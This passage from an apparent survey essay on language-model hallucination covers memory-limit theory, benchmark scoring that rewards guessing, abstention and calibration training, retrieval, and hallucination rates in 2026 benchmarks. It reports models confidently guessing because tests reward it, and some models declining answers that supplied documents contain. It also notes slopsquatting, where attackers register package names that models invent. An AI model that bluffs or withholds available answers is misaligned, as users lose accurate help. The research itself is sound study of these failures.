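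How often such facts appear in training data still matters. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) reports that models make fewer errors in naming a paper's authors when the paper has more citations, across models and disciplines. Citations are only a stand-in for how often a paper appears in training data. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) counted word sequences in the training text itself and found that prompts with more common sequences led to fewer hallucinated answers on average. Both results are correlations, and either missing facts or limited memory could explain them.

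Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, isolate the effect of memory. They assume that the model has seen every fact and may treat everything else as false, so it doesn't have to guess about unseen truths and only has to recognize the facts it has seen.

They compare this task to a Bloom filter, a compact way of storing a list so that a program can check whether an item is on it. The filter is a row of bits that all start at 0. To add an item, the program computes a few positions from the item's text and sets the bits there to 1. To check an item, it computes the positions the same way and answers "yes" if all those bits are 1. Every item on the list gets a "yes", but so does an item that isn't on the list if other items happen to have set all its bits. These false answers become more likely as the row gets shorter.

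Guo and Li prove that a language model with limited memory does best by making the same kind of error. They score the model with the usual logarithmic penalty, which is mild for slight doubt and severe for confident mistakes. The best strategy gives zero confidence to most false statements and the same high confidence to all facts and the remaining false statements. The share of false statements that get this high confidence is 2 to the power of −b, where b is the number of bits of memory the model uses per fact.

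| Bits per fact | False statements accepted as facts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 20 | about 1 in a million |

These are shares of all possible false statements, not of the model's answers, so even a small share can be a large number. If there are 10,000 valid ID numbers among 10 trillion possible ones, a model with 20 bits per valid number accepts about 9.5 million invalid numbers as valid. How often this matters depends on how often a user or the model itself produces one of them.

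Raising the confidence threshold doesn't remove these errors, because a threshold strict enough to reject them also rejects every fact. A model can reduce them by using its memory differently, so that it fails to recognize some facts. By Guo and Li's formula, a model with 4 bits per fact that recognizes every fact accepts at least 6.3% of false statements. If it may fail to recognize half of the facts, the minimum falls to about 0.1%. Abstention therefore helps here too, but the model loses many correct answers.

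Guo and Li trained very small networks to recognize 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. The networks gave some false strings the same high confidence as true ones, and used about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for their error rates. They then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a model of about two billion parameters, on 10,000 random ID numbers or real book numbers (ISBNs). Across 12 runs, the model came within 14–22% of the minimum. Its earlier training made it learn faster but didn't improve the trade-off between information used and error rate.

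The fine-tuned model stored only 0.17–0.27 bits per trainable parameter, compared with about 2 bits in the small networks. A model's size is thus a poor predictor of how much it can store about one family of facts, because the same parameters also store grammar, reasoning and everything else it has learned.

The memory limit assumes that the facts follow no pattern and that the model answers from its parameters alone. Guo and Li conclude that removing every false "yes" takes unlimited memory, but this holds only as the number of possible statements grows without end. An exact list of the ID numbers above needs about 31 bits per number, which a database can easily store. A model that can consult the database doesn't need to store the numbers in its parameters.

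### Problems that force a given error rate

*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) ranks problems by the lowest error rate any algorithm can achieve on them. It uses a game in which an opponent secretly picks one "language", meaning an infinite set of strings, from a known collection. At each step the opponent reveals a new string from the language, and the algorithm must reply with a string that is also in the language but that the opponent hasn't shown yet.

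In one of their collections, the algorithm can be forced to make infinitely many errors, but its error rate shrinks to zero. The collection is built on a tree in which every branching point has two branches. The first point holds one string, each point on the next level holds two, each point on the level after that holds three, and so on. Each language consists of all the strings along one endless path. Once the opponent reveals a string from some point, the algorithm can safely reply with the others stored there. It has to guess only when the opponent has used up the strings at that point and is about to choose a branch, and the opponent can always choose so that the guess is wrong. After 100 levels the algorithm has made 100 errors in 5,050 steps, or about 2%. After 1,000 levels the rate is about 0.2%.

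Panigrahi and colleagues can force any error rate by changing how many strings at each point are fixed. For a 30% error rate, each language includes eight fixed strings from every point on its path, plus two that the opponent picks from a pool of 20. The algorithm can reply safely for seven steps. For the next three, it cannot know which strings the opponent will include, so the opponent can make all three replies wrong. The collection of all infinite sets of whole numbers is at the far end of the ranking. For this collection, the opponent always reveals a number larger than any so far, and the algorithm never replies correctly.

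These results don't give an error rate for real models. As in the diagonal proofs, the correct answers depend on the algorithm's replies, which isn't true of real facts. The algorithm also isn't allowed to abstain or look anything up. The ranking also needs uncountable collections, which are too large to put in a numbered list. Kleinberg and Mullainathan had already shown that, for every countable collection, some algorithm stops making errors after finitely many steps. The languages that computer programs can recognize form a countable collection, because the programs can be listed. This collection includes the set of valid programs in any ordinary programming language, so the result covers them, although it doesn't limit how long the algorithm may take to stop making errors.

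### How far the bounds reach code

Code mixes arbitrary facts with learnable rules. A model can't work out from a rule what a package is called, or whether a function expects a timeout in seconds or milliseconds. If the training data mention such a detail once or never, the reasoning about birthdays applies to it. Syntax, arithmetic and standard algorithms follow rules, so a model can get them right even in programs that nobody has written before. Errors in applying these rules come from weaknesses of the model, and better models can reduce them because the once-seen bound doesn't apply.

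Many function names are partly predictable because programmers follow conventions. If those conventions leave four equally plausible names for a function, a model that picks one will be right a quarter of the time and hallucinate otherwise. That is far better than guessing a birthday, but the wrong names also look much more convincing to a reader.

*On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (Jain, Kwiatkowski et al., 2024) measured how rarity affects calls to cloud services. Only 38.6% of GPT-4o's calls to rarely mentioned functions were valid. Supplying documentation raised this to 47.9%. GPT-4o is an old model, so these figures are weak evidence of current error rates, but the difficulty with rare functions is what one would expect from the bounds.

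Supplying documentation lowered the share of valid calls to common functions by 39 percentage points when the search tool was poor. Jain and colleagues got better results by retrieving documentation only when the function was missing from an index or the model's confidence was low. This raised GPT-4o's overall share of valid calls by 8.2 percentage points.

Looking up package and function names removes the assumption behind the memory limit and the once-seen bound. If a registry holds five million names of 20 characters each, the full list takes up 100 megabytes, and a program can check every import against it. Kalai and Vempala similarly argue that if software can check claims against a supplied document, it can filter out the false ones, so outputting them is not statistically inevitable.

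A package registry shows that a name exists, but not that the package does what the model claims. It doesn't rule out slopsquatting either, in which attackers register package names that models tend to invent. The list of functions must also match the installed version, since a function in the newest release may be missing from the one in use.

Running the code provides another kind of evidence. Das and Srivastava suggest that such feedback could reduce hallucination even in a model that keeps producing new statements. When a call fails, an agent learns that one of its guesses was wrong, so the remaining guesses are no longer equally likely. The statistical bounds describe a base model that gets no such feedback before it answers.

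Other arbitrary facts in engineering aren't in any list. An old database may have a column of temperatures with no record of the unit, or a program may skip a safety check for a reason known only to an engineer who has left. If the surrounding data don't determine the answer, the model can only guess or say that it does not know.

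## Can models be trained to say that they do not know?

Training models to say that they do not know can greatly reduce false answers. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cut the share of questions that a small model answered falsely from 54% to 19%. Results like this support Kalai and colleagues' view that hallucination is an engineering problem, which persists because developers reward guessing. But abstention only works if something signals that the answer may be wrong, and current methods find no such signal for many errors.

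### Why guessing pays

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing scores better than abstaining however small p is. For example, a blind guess at someone's birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for admitting ignorance. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a scale of 1 to 10. The grading instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help solve the user's problem and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some factual errors, so a partly false answer can outscore "I don't know".

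Developers use benchmark scores to choose training data, methods and models. A technique that turns wrong guesses into abstentions doesn't raise these scores, and it lowers them if it also removes some correct guesses. Kalai and colleagues conclude that new hallucination tests will have little effect as long as the main leaderboards reward guessing.

### What a wrong answer should cost

Some school exams deduct points for wrong answers, and Kalai and colleagues propose the same for language models, with the penalty stated in the question. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. The expected score for answering is

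p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

This is zero when L = p/(1 − p). To make answering worthwhile only when the model's confidence is above a threshold t, the penalty must therefore be

L = t/(1 − t)

| Threshold t | Penalty L | Expected score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

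A model that is 80% confident should answer at the first three thresholds and abstain at the last. The penalty for a wrong answer rises steeply at higher thresholds, to 99 at 99% and 999 at 99.9%. The rule doesn't calibrate the model, so an overconfident model will still answer too often.

These penalties change the ranking of the two 2025 OpenAI models whose SimpleQA results appeared earlier. The scores below are calculated from those results and given in points per 100 questions.

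| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | Always "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% | 0% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% | 0% |
| Declined | 52% | 1% | 100% |
| Score, no penalty | 22 | 24 | 0 |
| Score, t = 0.5 | −4 | −51 | 0 |
| Score, t = 0.75 | −56 | −201 | 0 |
| Score, t = 0.9 | −212 | −651 | 0 |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate, but it gives almost three times as many wrong answers as the other model. A penalty of only 0.05 points per error would reverse their ranking. At a threshold of 0.5 or higher, a program that always prints "I don't know" beats both models.

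The models were not told about these penalties, so they could not adjust to them. When Kalai and colleagues reran the comparison without mentioning any scoring, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of the questions correctly and o4-mini 20.6%. When the prompt told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini answered 21.8% correctly and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy without that instruction came from declining to answer, not from having less knowledge.

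### Training with a penalty

Developers can build the same penalty into reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and a program adjusts the model to make the highly rewarded ones more likely. Wei and colleagues gave +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Their training method, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the abstentions score above average and become more likely. If correct answers outnumber wrong ones, the average is above zero and abstentions become less likely.

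The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, averaged over four sets of factual questions. The model had access to retrieved documents.

| | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% | 59% |
| Trained to be correct only | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% | 48% |
| Trained with the penalty | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 30% |

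Training for correctness alone almost eliminated abstention. The penalty removed more than half of the remaining errors but also reduced correct answers by about eight per 100 questions.

The chosen reward partly explains the 30% of answers that were still wrong. A penalty of 1 corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.5, so a model that is 51% confident should answer. That threshold is far too low for most engineering work. A fixed reward can also make a model abstain too often. *KARL* (2026) describes how wrong answers and abstentions can dominate the groups early in training, which pushes the model toward abstaining. If it abstains every time, all the rewards in a group are equal and it stops learning.

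An elevator controller and a study aid need different thresholds, and training a separate model for each would be expensive. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained a single model to follow a target accuracy stated in the prompt. An earlier method had failed at this, and they traced much of the failure to a step in GRPO that divides rewards by their spread within a group of sampled answers. Suppose a model abstains six times out of eight and answers wrongly twice. After the division, each abstention counts as +0.58 and each wrong answer as −1.73, whether the penalty for a wrong answer was 1 or 9, so the model gets almost no information about how serious an error is.

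He and colleagues removed the division. They also gradually scaled down the rewards for high targets, because the huge penalties at those targets would otherwise have dominated training. They scaled the rewards for right and wrong answers by the same factor, so the confidence at which answering is worthwhile did not change.

They tested a four-billion-parameter model on eight benchmarks. As the target accuracy rose from 10% to 90%, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%, nine points short of the highest target. The model met every target on grade-school math problems, where it could judge its own work. On a version of SimpleQA, where it knew only about 5% of the answers, its accuracy averaged 38 points below the target, almost the same shortfall as for a model not trained to abstain.

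### Rewarding honest confidence

A model can also answer every question and state how confident it is, so that the user can decide whether to rely on the answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train for this with the reward

reward = c − (q − c)²

where q is the stated confidence and c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer with 90% confidence earns −0.81, but with 10% confidence only −0.01. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when q = p, and it then equals p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its real chance of success.

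Damani and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions, removing some of the paragraphs needed to answer them. Accuracy was 62.1%, against 63.0% with ordinary training. The calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, fell from 0.37 to 0.03. On six other sets of questions, the error was 0.21, against 0.46 with ordinary training, so stated confidence was still off by 21 percentage points on average.

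Low calibration error also doesn't mean that a model rarely hallucinates. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model is perfectly calibrated if it is always wrong and always states 0% confidence. Someone still has to withhold the low-confidence answers, and the confidence figures may be too coarse for that. When He and colleagues tested a model trained by this method, it gave confidence only in steps of ten percentage points, so a user could not set a threshold of 95%.

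### Answering from retrieved documents

In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents and adds the passages it finds to the prompt. This can supply facts that the model never learned or could not store. Wei and colleagues also measured the effect of retrieval on models that had not yet been trained to abstain. Retrieval raised the share of questions that Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly from 23% to 39% and lowered the share it got wrong from 61% to 47%. With Llama-3.1-8B, correct answers rose from 32% to 38%, but wrong answers also rose, from 53% to 54%, because the model abstained less often.

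When the search finds nothing useful, the model's response depends on its instructions. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) describes a system that was told to answer only from the supplied text. Given three true but off-topic passages, it abstained in all 147 runs. With ordinary search results, it was about six points less accurate than with no documents at all, partly because it would not say which team Colin Kaepernick had played for, a question it answered correctly without documents. The questions concerned well-known subjects, which favors answering from memory. For questions about a safety standard, an engineer may want the system to refuse to answer from memory.

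Passages that almost answer the question are more dangerous than passages that leave the answer out. *CLADE* (2026) replaced the specific answer in pages with a broad category, as if a page said "a relational database" when the question was which one. Correct answers fell by 21.0 percentage points, while abstentions rose by 11.5 points and wrong answers by 9.5. The models abstained 17.4 points more often when the edit deleted the whole sentence than when it left the category in. Telling the models not to answer from a broad category made them abstain more often, but they still didn't distinguish a category from a specific answer.

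Misleading sources can also make a model more confident in its wrong answers. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 by supplying false passages for questions they could already answer from memory. As the share of false text rose, the models gave more wrong answers and expressed them more confidently. Both models are old, but any system that relies on its sources can repeat the errors in them.

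Some systems check the evidence before answering. *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (2026), by researchers at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems and Volkswagen, describes a filter that keeps only passages with a high chance of coming from the right source. The filter improved answers by up to 6% on some datasets. Its statistical guarantee doesn't always hold, because it assumes that new cases resemble those used to set the filter, and whether they do depends on how the search works.

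*I Don't Know* (2026) made a GPT-based system check its certainty. The number of questions it answered confidently fell from 22 to 12 out of 30 with relevant documents, and from 19 to 6 with incomplete ones. In 720 runs, the checks never replaced one answer with a different one, so they only made the system more cautious, even when the documents were relevant.

### Longer reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. This helps with errors that a model can find by working through the problem, such as miscounting letters in the word "DEEPSEEK". It helps less when the model lacks the necessary fact.

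*HalluWorld* (2026) tested models on simulated worlds whose true state is known. GPT-5.5's hallucination rate was 4.8% both with reasoning switched off and with a high reasoning budget. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 7.2% without reasoning to 8.1% with the maximum budget, and on questions about causes it rose from 19.7% to 27.1%.

*PhantomBench* (2026) tested models with questions about things that do not exist, and found higher hallucination rates in reasoning models than in other models. The models may also differ in their training, so this does not show that reasoning causes hallucination. A larger reasoning budget did not raise the rate, and GPT-OSS-20B hallucinated less at the medium reasoning setting than at the low one. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, reviewed 58 sources and found no matched comparison in which a method that improved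 reasoning also made a model less reliable about facts.

The two kinds of error therefore call for different training. *REIN* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to review its reasoning before it answers and rewards "I don't know" when none of the model's sampled attempts reaches the correct answer. During training, an answer key shows which questions are beyond the model, but in use the model must recognize them without one.

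### Looking for signs of uncertainty

If a model invents an answer, it may invent a different one when asked again. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested a method based on this with four frontier models and the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. Each model answered each question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the system gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The error rates below are derived from the published scores, and each figure is a share of all questions.

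| | Correct, single answer | Correct, with check | Wrong, single answer | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed roughly two to four wrong answers for every correct one it lost. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers would still score all four models lower with the check than without it. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the check improved every model's score at every penalty. For the zero-penalty case, however, the researchers changed the check to pick the better of the two answers. Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they were still strongly overconfident even when the prompt stated the penalty for an error.

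Sampling catches errors that vary from one attempt to the next. It misses errors that the model repeats, such as a misconception or an invented function name that closely follows a library's conventions. Even after the check, a quarter of the answers GPT-5 gave were wrong. The check also requires a second answer and a comparison for every question.

Reading uncertainty directly from the model would take less computation. The simplest signal is the probability the model assigns to the words of its answer. *CalibraRL* (2026) found that accuracy generally rises with this probability, but that a substantial share of wrong answers also have high probabilities, so its training method penalizes confident errors more heavily. In *CLADE*, wrong guesses based on a broad category had average probabilities of 0.77 to 0.99 in models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, so a threshold of 0.75 would have accepted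 many of them.

Researchers can also train a small classifier, called a probe, on the numbers inside the network. Damani and colleagues built a simple one. Its calibration error was 0.10 on the type of question it was trained on and 0.38 on other types. In both cases it was barely better than chance at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) adjusts the internal signals that influence whether a model answers. Moderate adjustment cut the rate of unwarranted answers from 35% to 14% in Phi-4 mini, but only from 28% to 26% in Gemma 12B. Extreme adjustment returned Phi-4 mini to its original rate and reduced Gemma's to 11%. A setting that works for one model can therefore do little or nothing for another, so developers would have to recalibrate it for each new model.

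### Does abstention hide the problem?

One objection to all these methods is that they make a model answer less often without adding to its knowledge. A falsehood that the model has learned stays in its parameters and can reappear when someone words the question differently. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) gives some support to this objection, finding that models can memorize false statements from their own reasoning during post-training and later choose them even when they have the option to abstain. In a small sample of 39 questions whose options included both the true fact and the hallucination, the model chose the truth 27 times before training and 15 times after one pass through the training data, while its choices of the hallucination rose from 8 to 14.

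Giving models an option to abstain also doesn't ensure that they use it. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) removed the correct answer from multiple-choice medical questions and offered "insufficient information" as an option. Most models still tended to pick a wrong answer.

Abstention can prevent harm without repairing the model's knowledge. An engineer who reads "I don't know the load limit" will look it up rather than risk building to a false one. An abstention also shows where the system needs better documents or a human expert, which a fluent guess would hide. I therefore find the objection unconvincing, provided that developers report how often the model abstains and how many of the answers it gives are wrong.

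A more serious objection is that models that abstain can withhold useful answers. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) measured how often models declined to answer even though the supplied documents contained the answer. The rate was 12% for the large Qwen3-235B model and higher for some smaller models. Users may also prefer a product that always answers, at least until a wrong answer harms them. A developer who adds abstention therefore sees measured accuracy fall and may lose customers, while much of the benefit goes unnoticed because it consists of errors that never occur.

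### Abstention in the middle of a coding task

SWE-bench, an influential programming benchmark, contains 2,294 problems from real software projects and checks whether the model's patch passes the tests. A wrong patch and an honest report of failure both score zero, so the model has the same incentive to guess as in a quiz. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold in benchmarks like this one. With a threshold of 75%, an agent would lose three points for a patch that fails and none for reporting that it was stuck.

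A coding agent usually has better options than answering or giving up. Suppose it is 80% sure of a parameter's name, and a correct name earns 1 point while a wrong one loses 9. Using the name has an expected score of −1.0, and stopping scores 0. If searching the installed library deducts 0.1 points and raises the agent's confidence to 99%, the expected score is 0.99 − 0.09 − 0.1, or 0.8, so searching is the best option. Training that rewards only the final patch teaches this less directly, because a lucky guess earns as much as a careful search.

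The threshold for each step must also be higher than the threshold for the whole task. If a task depends on 20 independent choices and each is 90% likely to be right, the chance that all are right is 12%. To raise that chance to 90%, each choice must be about 99.5% likely to be right. Real choices are not independent, and an agent can correct some errors, but a model that follows a 90% target on single questions may still be unreliable over a long task.

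An agent that stopped at every doubt would be useless, so it should go ahead with guesses it can test and flag those it can't. If it gets a function name wrong and the program fails at once, it loses only a few seconds. But a wrong guess about whether a column of temperatures is in Celsius or Fahrenheit may never produce an error message. In that case the agent should ask, or finish the rest of the work and report that it assumed Celsius and found nothing to confirm it. The engineer can then check the assumption before running the program.

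There is little direct evidence that training produces this behavior. Wei, Damani, He and their colleagues trained their models on short factual questions and math problems, each with a single answer that a program can check against a key. In a coding task, the grader would also have to judge whether the agent stopped for a good reason, whether it could have found the missing fact itself, and whether its final report mentions every remaining gap.

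## How often do current models hallucinate?

In tests published in October and November 2026, leading models answered about 2% to 22% of questions incorrectly. The range is wide because the tests differ in difficulty and the models differ in how readily they decline to answer. Error rates have fallen quickly since late 2025, but the models with the most knowledge still get about a fifth of hard questions wrong when they answer from memory.

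### Easy tasks, tried more than once

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people can answer without expertise. One task is to count how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Another is to name the color of the third letter of each word on a pictured neon sign. The prompts form 136 families of four close variants.

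The exam measures both whether a model can do a task at all and whether it does the task every time. If a model is right on 97% of its tries, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of four succeeds is 99.9999%, but the chance that all four succeed is only 88.5%. One success may be enough for someone who can recognize a correct answer, but an automated process that uses every answer depends on all four being right.

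The top five models succeeded on 96–98% of single tries, and each succeeded at least once in all 136 families. But they succeeded on every try in only 80.5–92.4% of the families (85.8% on average), so even the best model failed at least once in about ten families. The weakest model in the study succeeded at least once in nearly every family, but on every try in fewer than a fifth of them.

These figures overstate how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Kelly and colleagues built each family from a prompt that at least one of five earlier models had failed in four tries, and they chose prompts on which a failure would look absurd.

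Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Longer reasoning reduced these errors much less than it reduced errors on text and symbols. Older models have a similar weakness on Google's FACTS benchmark. According to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, Gemini 3 Pro was 83.8% accurate with web search and 76.4% accurate from memory, but only 46.1% accurate on questions about images. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 44.1% and 39.2% on images. These accuracy figures don't separate false answers from refusals and incomplete answers.

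Some failures on Humanity's First Exam are not hallucinations. Some prompts test whether a model follows strict instructions about format or what to leave out, and a reply can break these instructions without saying anything false. A wrong count of the coffee mugs in a picture is a false statement, so it is a hallucination if the definition depends only on the output. But the error comes from misreading the picture, so it is weak evidence of how often the same model would invent a software package or a clause in a standard.

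### Invented references have become rare

In 2023, Walters and Wilder checked whether the works that ChatGPT cited in short literature reviews existed. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 at the time, and 55% of its citations were fake. In *The shelf life of LLM findings* (2026), Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that these models rarely invent citations, though some still do.

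Queen and Zou of Stanford University retested this finding and 49 other widely cited findings about language models. They used 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026, and fitted a trend line for each effect against model release date. They called a finding expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained by September 2026.

| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
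|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | Fabricated citations, miscounted letters, wrong arithmetic in other number bases |
| Weakened | 17 | Invented package names, hallucinations in niche domains |
| Persists | 8 | |
| Strengthened | 3 | Models that judge text prefer their own writing |

An error classed as "expired" can still occur. A fifth of 55% is 11%, so a model that still invented 11% of its citations would fall within the limit. The verdict also describes the trend across models, and individual models can be much worse.

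Errors have fallen most where the answer follows a rule or appears often in training text, and less where the facts are rare, which is roughly what the statistical theory of base models would predict. Queen and Zou did not test this explanation, and developers may also have trained models specifically to avoid fake citations, which are embarrassing and easy to check.

Many published hallucination rates describe models that few people still use. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) reports that most of the 50 findings it examined had expired or substantially weakened within 15 months of publication. Turner adds that the study itself would probably have been out of date if it had spent months in peer review.

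### Hard questions from memory

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) tests what a model knows without web search or other tools. Its questions cover business, law, health, the humanities and social sciences, software engineering, and science and mathematics. The paper explains that this knowledge matters even for a model that can search, because a model asked about "MCP" (Model Context Protocol) will not find the right pages if it searches for "Multi Client Persistence".

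The test began in November 2025 with 6,000 questions. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced it with version 1.1, which drops questions that had become too easy or were already public, corrects ambiguous or faulty ones, and adds new ones. The new version has 3,000 questions, which each model answers once, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

As before, the test's hallucination rate is a share of the questions not answered correctly. Its net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. The table lists the newest results first. The last two columns are calculated from the others, and the figures marked "~" are calculated from the net score. Partly correct answers count here as unanswered.

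| Model | Correct, of all questions | Hallucination rate on the test | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.1, October 2026** | | | | |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | ~65% | 50% | 17% | 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | ~69% | 22% | 24% |
| **Version 1, September 2026** | | | | |
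| Gemini 4 Argon | 50% | 15% | 8% | 13% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 51% | 19% | 23% |
| **Version 1, spring 2026** | | | | |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 86% | 37% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | ~46% | 36% | 20% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 50% | 22% | 29% |

The October figures come from Artificial Analysis (2026) and the test's results page, and the September figures from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The spring hallucination rates come from Live in the Future, and the spring net scores from *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles and overall intelligence*.

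Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon have the same net score, 46. Claude Fable 5.1 answers about 90% of the questions and gets 22% of all questions wrong, while Gemini 4 Argon answers about half and gets 2% of all questions wrong. Their scores are equal because a wrong answer subtracts only as much as a correct one adds. If it subtracted three times as much, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 75%, Gemini 4 Argon would score 42 and Claude Fable 5.1 would score 2.

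Gemini 4 Carbon has a higher hallucination rate than Gemini 4 Argon, which came out about a month earlier. It gives about ten more correct answers per 100 questions and two or three more wrong ones, or roughly four additional correct answers for each additional error. That probably makes it the better model for a student who can look things up afterwards. If an error does more than four times as much harm as a correct answer does good, Gemini 4 Argon is the better choice.

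Gemini 4 Argon's rate fell from 15% to 4% within a month, although its accuracy hardly changed. GPT-6 Astra's rate fell only from 51% to 50% over the same period. The new questions probably caused much of the difference. A faulty answer key can make a correct answer count as wrong, and this distorts the rate most for a model that makes few real errors. On version 1, Gemini 4 Argon got about 8% of all questions wrong, so faults in a few percent of the questions could have caused much of its measured error. The drop to 4% therefore doesn't show that the model has improved by eleven points since September.

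### How fast are the errors falling?

When AA-Omniscience launched, all but three of the models it covered were more likely to give a wrong answer than a correct one. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 26% or 28% (the announcement gives both figures). GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had rates more than three times as high. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, only slightly above zero, and a hallucination rate of 48%. These figures imply that it answered about a third of the questions correctly and a third wrongly, and left the rest unanswered.

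Errors as a share of all questions have since fallen for all three of the largest American developers. OpenAI's fell from 37% for GPT-5.5 in the spring to 19% for GPT-6 Astra in September, and Google's fell from 22% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 8% for Gemini 4 Argon. Both comparisons use a single version of the test. The rate for Anthropic's Opus models fell from about a third in November 2025 to 20% in the spring and 17% in October, though the last figure comes from the revised questions.

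By contrast, the hallucination rate that Artificial Analysis reports for the Opus models has not fallen overall. It was 48% at launch, 36% in the spring and 50% in October. Claude Opus 5.5 knows the answers to many more questions than Claude Opus 4.7 did. But it gives a wrong answer to half of the questions it doesn't know, whereas Opus 4.7 did so for about a third. The newer model is therefore no better at recognizing when it doesn't know an answer.

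The two kinds of progress have different limits. More knowledge reduces errors only on questions whose answers the model has learned, and there will always be new releases, private documents and obscure facts it hasn't learned. Better abstention also reduces errors on questions that nobody anticipated. Google's results show that a large model can have a low hallucination rate on this test, and the training methods described earlier suggest several ways to achieve it.

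Developers now have a small incentive to make their models abstain. Version 5 of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which ranks models by overall ability, gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to the absence of hallucination. Under these weights, Gemini 4 Argon earns 9.6 of the 15 available points and Claude Opus 5.5 about 9.0, even though Claude Opus 5.5 answers far more questions correctly. Kalai and colleagues called for this kind of change to the main leaderboards, but a difference of half a point on a 100-point index is unlikely to outweigh users' preference for models that answer.

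### Conversations with citations

Most professional use involves answers of several paragraphs and follow-up questions, rather than short questions with a single answer. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models in conversations of this kind, with 250 opening questions each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second language model played the user and asked two follow-up questions. The tested model had to cite a source for its factual claims.

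For the three subjects other than programming, the hallucination rate is the share of checkable claims that fail. A program splits each response into claims, finds the cited sources and reads their full text, including PDFs. A claim fails if its source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. Checking only that the source exists would miss errors of the second kind. For example, one model correctly cited the paper that introduced the SimpleQA benchmark but said that its questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge", although the paper requires answers that don't change over time.

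Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest hallucination rate of the configurations tested, about 30%, compared with about 60% without search. GPT-5.2 Thinking had a rate of 38.2% with web search, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*. Fan and colleagues found more than 120 claims in a sample of ten responses, or about twelve per response. At a rate of 30%, a response of that length would contain three or four unsupported claims on average.

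Search makes it easier for a model to cite a source that exists, but the model must still describe the source correctly, which was harder even for the best models. Hallucinations also became more common in later turns of a conversation. The model receives the whole conversation at each turn, so once it has stated something false, the user can ask for more detail about it. Letting the model reason before answering reduced hallucinations, but more reasoning did not always reduce them further.

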